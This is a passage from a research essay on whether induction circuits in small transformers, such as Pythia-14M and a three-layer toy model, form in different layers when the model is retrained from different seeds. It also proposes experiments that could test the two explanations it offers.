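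The study cannot test whether retraining puts a circuit in different layers, because an induction circuit has only one possible position in a two-layer model. The four runs can differ only in which heads within each layer form the circuit.

### Larger models

No one seems to have published a count of how often a particular head or circuit changes layers in a model larger than Pythia-14M. Trott's data include nine runs each of Pythia-70M, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, but he groups their layers into bins of relative depth and averages over the seeds. The averages show some tendency for attention to the previous token to peak in the middle layers. Such a peak could come from nine runs that agree or from nine scattered around the middle, so the averages don't show how many runs had their strongest head in a given layer.

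Rivière and Trott studied Pythia-410M in detail, but only in its original training run. Heads that attended strongly to the cue appeared in several layers, mostly the first four and the last three of 24, so the position of the strongest head would be a poor summary of such a model. A count of how often the circuit changes layers would need to compare the scores of all the layers. Disabling six of the most consistent heads, in layers 1 to 6, had only a very small effect on average and none on the best-performing layer. A larger model may therefore have several heads that can do the same job, and retraining could change which of them is strongest without removing the others.

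Few groups can afford to train a large model many times. Van der Wal and colleagues limited their models to 410 million parameters because of the cost. They mention ten Llama-2 models with 7 billion parameters, each trained from a different seed on 210 billion tokens, but the developers had not released the checkpoints.

Researchers could use existing medium-sized models to get the first reasonably precise estimate of how often a whole induction circuit changes layers. They would need to locate the previous-token and induction heads in each model and confirm by ablation that they work together. PolyPythias has ten runs of the 24-layer Pythia-410M, although two trained abnormally. Bali and colleagues have released the weights of all their models, including 50 runs of each eight-layer design. With 50 runs, the 95 per cent margin of error on a share near one half would be about 14 percentage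 points, compared with more than 30 for nine runs.

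## Why retraining can move a circuit to another layer

The even split in Pythia-14M does not show why a particular run puts its previous-token head in layer 3 or layer 4. The clearest explanation so far comes from a model so small that its training can be described with seven numbers.

### Three layers and three possible circuits

*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* studies a transformer with three layers, one attention head per layer and no MLPs. Each training sequence contains four pairs of tokens followed by the first token of one pair, and the model has to predict the second token in that pair. The tokens keep getting new random embeddings, so the model cannot memorise the pairs and has to use an induction circuit. The circuit can occupy layers 1 and 2, 1 and 3, or 2 and 3.

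The seven numbers measure how strongly the weights perform three kinds of operation, and their subscripts give the layers involved. The number $p_i$ is how strongly the head in layer $i$ attends to the previous token, and $m_{ij}$ is how strongly the head in layer $j$ attends to positions where the head in layer $i$ has stored a copy of the current token. The number $r_j$ is how strongly the output reads the token that the head in layer $j$ copied.

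| Circuit | Previous-token attention | Matching | Readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers 1 and 2 | $p_1$ | $m_{12}$ | $r_2$ |
| Layers 1 and 3 | $p_1$ | $m_{13}$ | $r_3$ |
| Layers 2 and 3 | $p_2$ | $m_{23}$ | $r_3$ |

Each number multiplies a fixed matrix. For example, the product of the query and key matrices in layer 1 contains the term $p_1 M$, where $M$ maps each position's embedding to the previous position's. The paper proves that if all the weights start as sums of such matrices, training on the average gradient keeps them in that form. Researchers can then follow a few numbers instead of every weight.

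A two-layer version of the model has 28 of these numbers, and only four grew appreciably during training. Three make up the induction circuit, and the fourth stores memorised pairs. When the researchers kept only the induction circuit's three numbers, accuracy on pairs the model could not have memorised was 75 per cent, compared with 77 per cent for the full model. Removing any one of the three reduced accuracy to 5 per cent or less.

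### A map of two starting values

For each of several thousand seeds, the researchers drew the three-layer model's starting values of $m_{12}$ and $m_{23}$ at random between 0 and 0.6, set all the other numbers to zero and trained the model for up to 12,000 steps. After every step, they discarded any part of the weights that the seven numbers do not describe.

They used ablation to identify the winning circuit, rebuilding each trained model three times and each time keeping only one circuit's three numbers. The winner was the circuit whose version had the lowest loss on a fixed set of sequences. Plotting the winner against the two starting values gives a map with a region for each circuit.

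How large a circuit's own numbers are at the start only partly predicts whether it wins. The circuit in layers 2 and 3 tends to win when $m_{23}$ starts large. But the circuit in layers 1 and 3 wins in part of the map even though its own three numbers start at zero in every run, and it benefits from a large $m_{12}$, which it does not use. The circuit in layers 1 and 2 seems to need a large $m_{12}$ and also a large $m_{23}$, which is one of the numbers for the circuit in layers 2 and 3.

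The region for layers 2 and 3 has sharp boundaries with the other two regions, so a small change in a starting value can switch the winner. The boundary between the other two is blurred. According to the paper, those two circuits cooperate, because both use the previous-token head in layer 1 and their induction heads are in different layers. A model could develop both, and a slight difference in loss would then determine which one counts as the winner.

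The circuit in layers 2 and 3 competes with both because it uses the same layers differently. It needs layer 2 to attend to the previous token, while the circuit in layers 1 and 2 needs layer 2 to find matches. It uses layer 3 to look for matches in what layer 2 stored, while the circuit in layers 1 and 3 uses layer 3 to look in what layer 1 stored.

### How a weight in one circuit can help another

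A circuit works only if all its parts work, which makes the growth of each part depend on the others. Singh and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model in which three vectors must multiply to give a target. With single numbers instead of vectors and a target of 1, the loss is $\frac{1}{2}(1-abc)^2$, and gradient descent increases $a$ at the rate

$$(1-abc)\,bc.$$

When $b$ and $c$ are small, $a$ hardly grows. Once they are larger, each of the three makes the others grow faster. As a result, training shows a long plateau followed by a sudden improvement.

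The same reasoning extends to three circuits. The following simplification is not from either paper. Let the combined output be

$$F = p_1 m_{12} r_2 + p_1 m_{13} r_3 + p_2 m_{23} r_3,$$

with the loss $\frac{1}{2}(1-F)^2$. Then $p_1$ and $m_{13}$ grow at the rates

$$(1-F)(m_{12} r_2 + m_{13} r_3) \qquad \text{and} \qquad (1-F)\,p_1 r_3.$$

If all seven numbers are 0.1, $p_1$ grows at a rate of about 0.02. Raising $m_{12}$ to 0.5 triples that rate. The circuit in layers 1 and 3 also uses $p_1$, so $m_{13}$ grows faster as $p_1$ increases. A large $m_{12}$ can therefore give the circuit in layers 1 and 3 a previous-token head sooner than it would otherwise have developed one.

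The researchers tentatively suggest that $m_{23}$ acts indirectly. A large $m_{23}$ strengthens the circuit in layers 2 and 3. That circuit inhibits the one in layers 1 and 3, which lets the one in layers 1 and 2 win. The training curves they plot for 12 seeds appear to support this explanation.

This account doesn't explain why the boundary between the circuit in layers 1 and 3 and the circuit in layers 2 and 3 is sharp, even though they also share a component, the readout $r_3$. In the simplified formula, a large $m_{23}$ makes $r_3$ grow faster, which should help the circuit in layers 1 and 3. The inhibition must come from something the formula leaves out, perhaps the requirement that a head's attention weights at each position add up to 1. The paper also doesn't explain why the circuit in layers 1 and 3 beats the one in layers 1 and 2 when only $m_{12}$ has a head start. One test would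 be to hold $p_2$ at zero throughout training, which disables the circuit in layers 2 and 3, and see whether the circuit in layers 1 and 3 wins where it previously lost.

Circuits can also compete without using the same layer. The factor $1-F$ appears in every growth rate, so once one circuit has solved the task, the others stop growing. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* proves a result of this kind for the two-layer model when common tokens have usual partners that the model can memorise. After the model has memorised them, the gradient that builds the induction circuit shrinks by a factor of about

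$$f + (1-f)\,v,$$

where $f$ is the share of rare tokens, which have no memorised partner, and $v$ is the share of common tokens that appear with an unusual partner. If $f$ is 20 per cent and $v$ is 10 per cent, the induction circuit receives only 28 per cent of the gradient it would have had otherwise. It still forms, but later.

### What the map leaves out

The proof assumes that what each head copies is fixed and that each head writes to its own fixed part of the residual stream. Training can change only where the heads attend and what the output reads. In an ordinary transformer, heads also have to learn what to copy, and their outputs overlap. The paper only sketches how the theory might extend to that case.

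The proof also requires symmetric data. Swapping one pair of common tokens for another must leave the training distribution unchanged, and the distances between pairs must carry no information. Ordinary text has neither property. The proof shows that weights which start in the special form keep it. It does not show that other weights move towards that form, though the researchers saw this happen in their experiments.

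The paper does not report how often training from ordinary random weights produces each circuit, and the area of a circuit's region on the map does not measure this. Ordinary initialisation gives every direction in the weights a small random value, positive or negative. In a random 256-by-256 matrix, the size used in this model, any one direction typically accounts for only about 1/256 of the matrix's total length. Ordinary starting points would therefore probably lie near the corner of the map where both values are close to zero, and the five numbers that the researchers set to zero would be about as large as the two they varied. A circuit could fill half the map and still be rare in ordinary training if its region did not reach that corner.

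The same paper has a small comparison that does not depend on the map. Two five-layer models, again with one head per layer, learned a two-step lookup, finding the partner of A and then the partner of that partner. The first of the main heads was in layer 1 of both models, but the later two were in layers 3 and 4 of one model and layers 2 and 3 of the other.

However, one model did part of the lookup by position while the other used the token's identity, so under a strict definition these are not the same circuit. The main components alone achieved 59 and 72 per cent accuracy, against 94 and 91 per cent for the full models, so other parts of the weights also contributed. The paper does not state how the two models' training differed.

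### Races between heads in one layer

A layer with only one head cannot easily perform two functions. Singh and colleagues trained an image-labelling model with eight heads in each of its two layers. Its induction heads can only be in layer 2, so the experiment shows how heads compete within a layer rather than between layers.

To find out whether the model needs several induction heads, Singh and colleagues retrained it from the same initial weights with only one head active in layer 2, repeating this for each of the eight heads. Every head learned the task by itself, but some took longer than others. Head 3 learned fastest, and it had also become the strongest when all eight trained together. The researchers suggest that the heads may be racing to reduce the loss.

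How fast each head learns alone does not fully explain the ranking. Head 1 was the second strongest in the full model but the third slowest to learn alone, perhaps because it learned faster with head 3 present. Across five sets of initial weights, heads that learned faster alone tended to be stronger in the full model, but the relationship was fairly loose.

Some details of the results differed between the five sets of initial weights, but changing the order of the data made little or no difference. This may not carry over to language models, because the training set consisted of 78,400 short sequences with the same structure. Its batches were therefore much alike, whereas batches of ordinary text vary far more.

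Another experiment shows how initial weights in one layer can be better suited to particular weights in another. The researchers froze the first layer of a fully trained model and trained a new second layer on top. The new layer learned much faster when it started from the same initial weights as the original model's second layer. First layers from two other seeds also contained working previous-token heads, but those heads stored the information in directions that suited this second layer less well. A large starting value of $m_{12}$ in the three-layer model represents a similar fit between two layers.

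Unlike the three-layer model, this one formed several induction heads whose contributions added up. Three previous-token heads in layer 1 provided their input, and one of these supported at least three different induction heads. The model learned faster with all eight heads than with any one of them alone. If layers have several heads, two circuits can use the same layer in different ways, which could remove much of the conflict seen in the three-layer model.

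### Outcomes with two peaks

Small random differences can lead to distinct outcomes in larger models too. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from hundreds of seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, one group of seeds did well and another did badly. The two groups remained when the researchers measured loss on a continuous scale, so counting only perfect answers did not cause the split.

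They also tested a pretrained language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. They replaced its last attention layer and its output layer with random weights, then continued training it 80 times with different seeds on news text mixed with MMLU questions. With 10 per cent MMLU data, one group of models scored close to zero because they had not learned to answer in the multiple-choice format. The other group scored 25 per cent, the level expected from guessing, or higher. With the same mixture, the larger Qwen2.5-1.5B had no group that scored close to zero.

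These two peaks reflect whether a model acquires an ability, not where the responsible circuit sits. All nine Pythia-14M runs developed a strong previous-token head, so none of them falls in a failing group. Two models that both acquire an ability might still have their circuits in different layers, and their scores would not show the difference.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, connect such differences between seeds to individual attention heads. In ten runs at each of the five PolyPythias sizes, they looked for the first saved checkpoint that completed a repeated sequence correctly. Some runs of the smaller models never succeeded. At 160 and 410 million parameters, all ten runs of each size did, but at different points in training.

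The researchers then took attention patterns from the first successful checkpoint and copied them into the checkpoint before it. They tested every head separately, picked the 16 with the largest effects and copied those patterns in at the same time. This restored most of the missing probability for the correct token, even though the earlier checkpoint's weights didn't change. In the repetition task, the important heads included a previous-token head and a head that copied the next item, and both were necessary.

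Baherwani and colleagues use this method to explain when an ability appears. Recording the layers of the selected heads in each run would also show whether those layers change between runs. Pythia-14M has only 24 heads, so selecting 16 would cover two-thirds of them, and a smaller number would be necessary.

### Testing the explanations on Pythia-14M

The split between layers 3 and 4 has two plausible explanations. The first is that a strong previous-token head in one layer prevents one from developing in the other, so each run has a strong head in only one of them. The second is that suitable heads form in both layers, and small differences determine which is slightly stronger.

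The three-layer model supports the first explanation. Only the circuit in layers 2 and 3 has its previous-token head in layer 2, so moving that head from layer 1 to layer 2 requires crossing one of the sharp boundaries. Crossing the blurred boundary moves only the induction head. If the same holds in Pythia-14M, its previous-token head should be clearly in one layer in each run.

But Pythia-14M has four heads per layer, so it has more room for circuits to coexist, as in the model that Singh and colleagues studied. Trott also found that scoring the heads differently changed the results for position, which suggests that some runs have closely matched heads in more than one layer. The second explanation therefore seems somewhat more likely, though the evidence is thin. Weight decay's stabilising effect does not help to choose between the two explanations, because it could weaken the influence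 of the initial weights in either case.

Existing models could provide a first test. For each run, let $R_3$ and $R_4$ be the highest previous-token scores in layers 3 and 4, and calculate

$$\Delta = R_4 - R_3.$$

If the layers suppress each other, the values should form two groups, one well below zero and one well above it. If the layers are close competitors, most values should lie near zero. Nine runs may be too few to tell the patterns apart, but researchers could make the same comparison between neighbouring layers in the larger sets of eight-layer models from Bali and colleagues.

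A stronger test would change the initial weights directly, but researchers should first check that these weights matter, since the split between layers could come from the batches. They could take the initial weights of a run whose head formed in layer 3 and train them ten more times with different batches. If the initial weights had no influence and the two layers were equally likely, all ten heads would form in layer 3 in only about one in 1,000 experiments. An even split would suggest that the data order matters more. The PolyPythias runs that vary only the initial weights or only the data order could give an early answer for a larger model.

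If the initial weights do matter, the next step is to move gradually between two sets of them. Let $w_A$ come from a run with the head in layer 3 and $w_B$ from a run with the head in layer 4, and train models from

$$w(t) = \sqrt{1-t}\;w_A + \sqrt{t}\;w_B$$

for values of $t$ between 0 and 1, always with the same batches. The square roots keep the spread of the random weights constant, so every point on the path is a typical random start. This avoids the main weakness of the three-layer map, whose starting values the researchers chose by hand.

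The experiment would take little compute, because strong attention to the previous token appears at around step 1,000. Training 21 models for 5,000 steps each takes 105,000 steps, fewer than one full run of Pythia-14M. If the layers compete, the score in layer 3 should drop sharply at some value of $t$ while the score in layer 4 rises sharply. If both layers have suitable heads, the two scores should change gradually and cross while both are high.

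At each value of $t$, researchers could remove the previous-token heads from one layer at a time and measure the loss on repeated random tokens, since attention scores alone would not show which head the model relies on. If the heads in the two layers compete, only one of the two removals should raise the loss much, and which one does should change abruptly along the path. If the competitors are closely matched, either removal alone might have little effect, so researchers would also have to remove the heads from both layers together.
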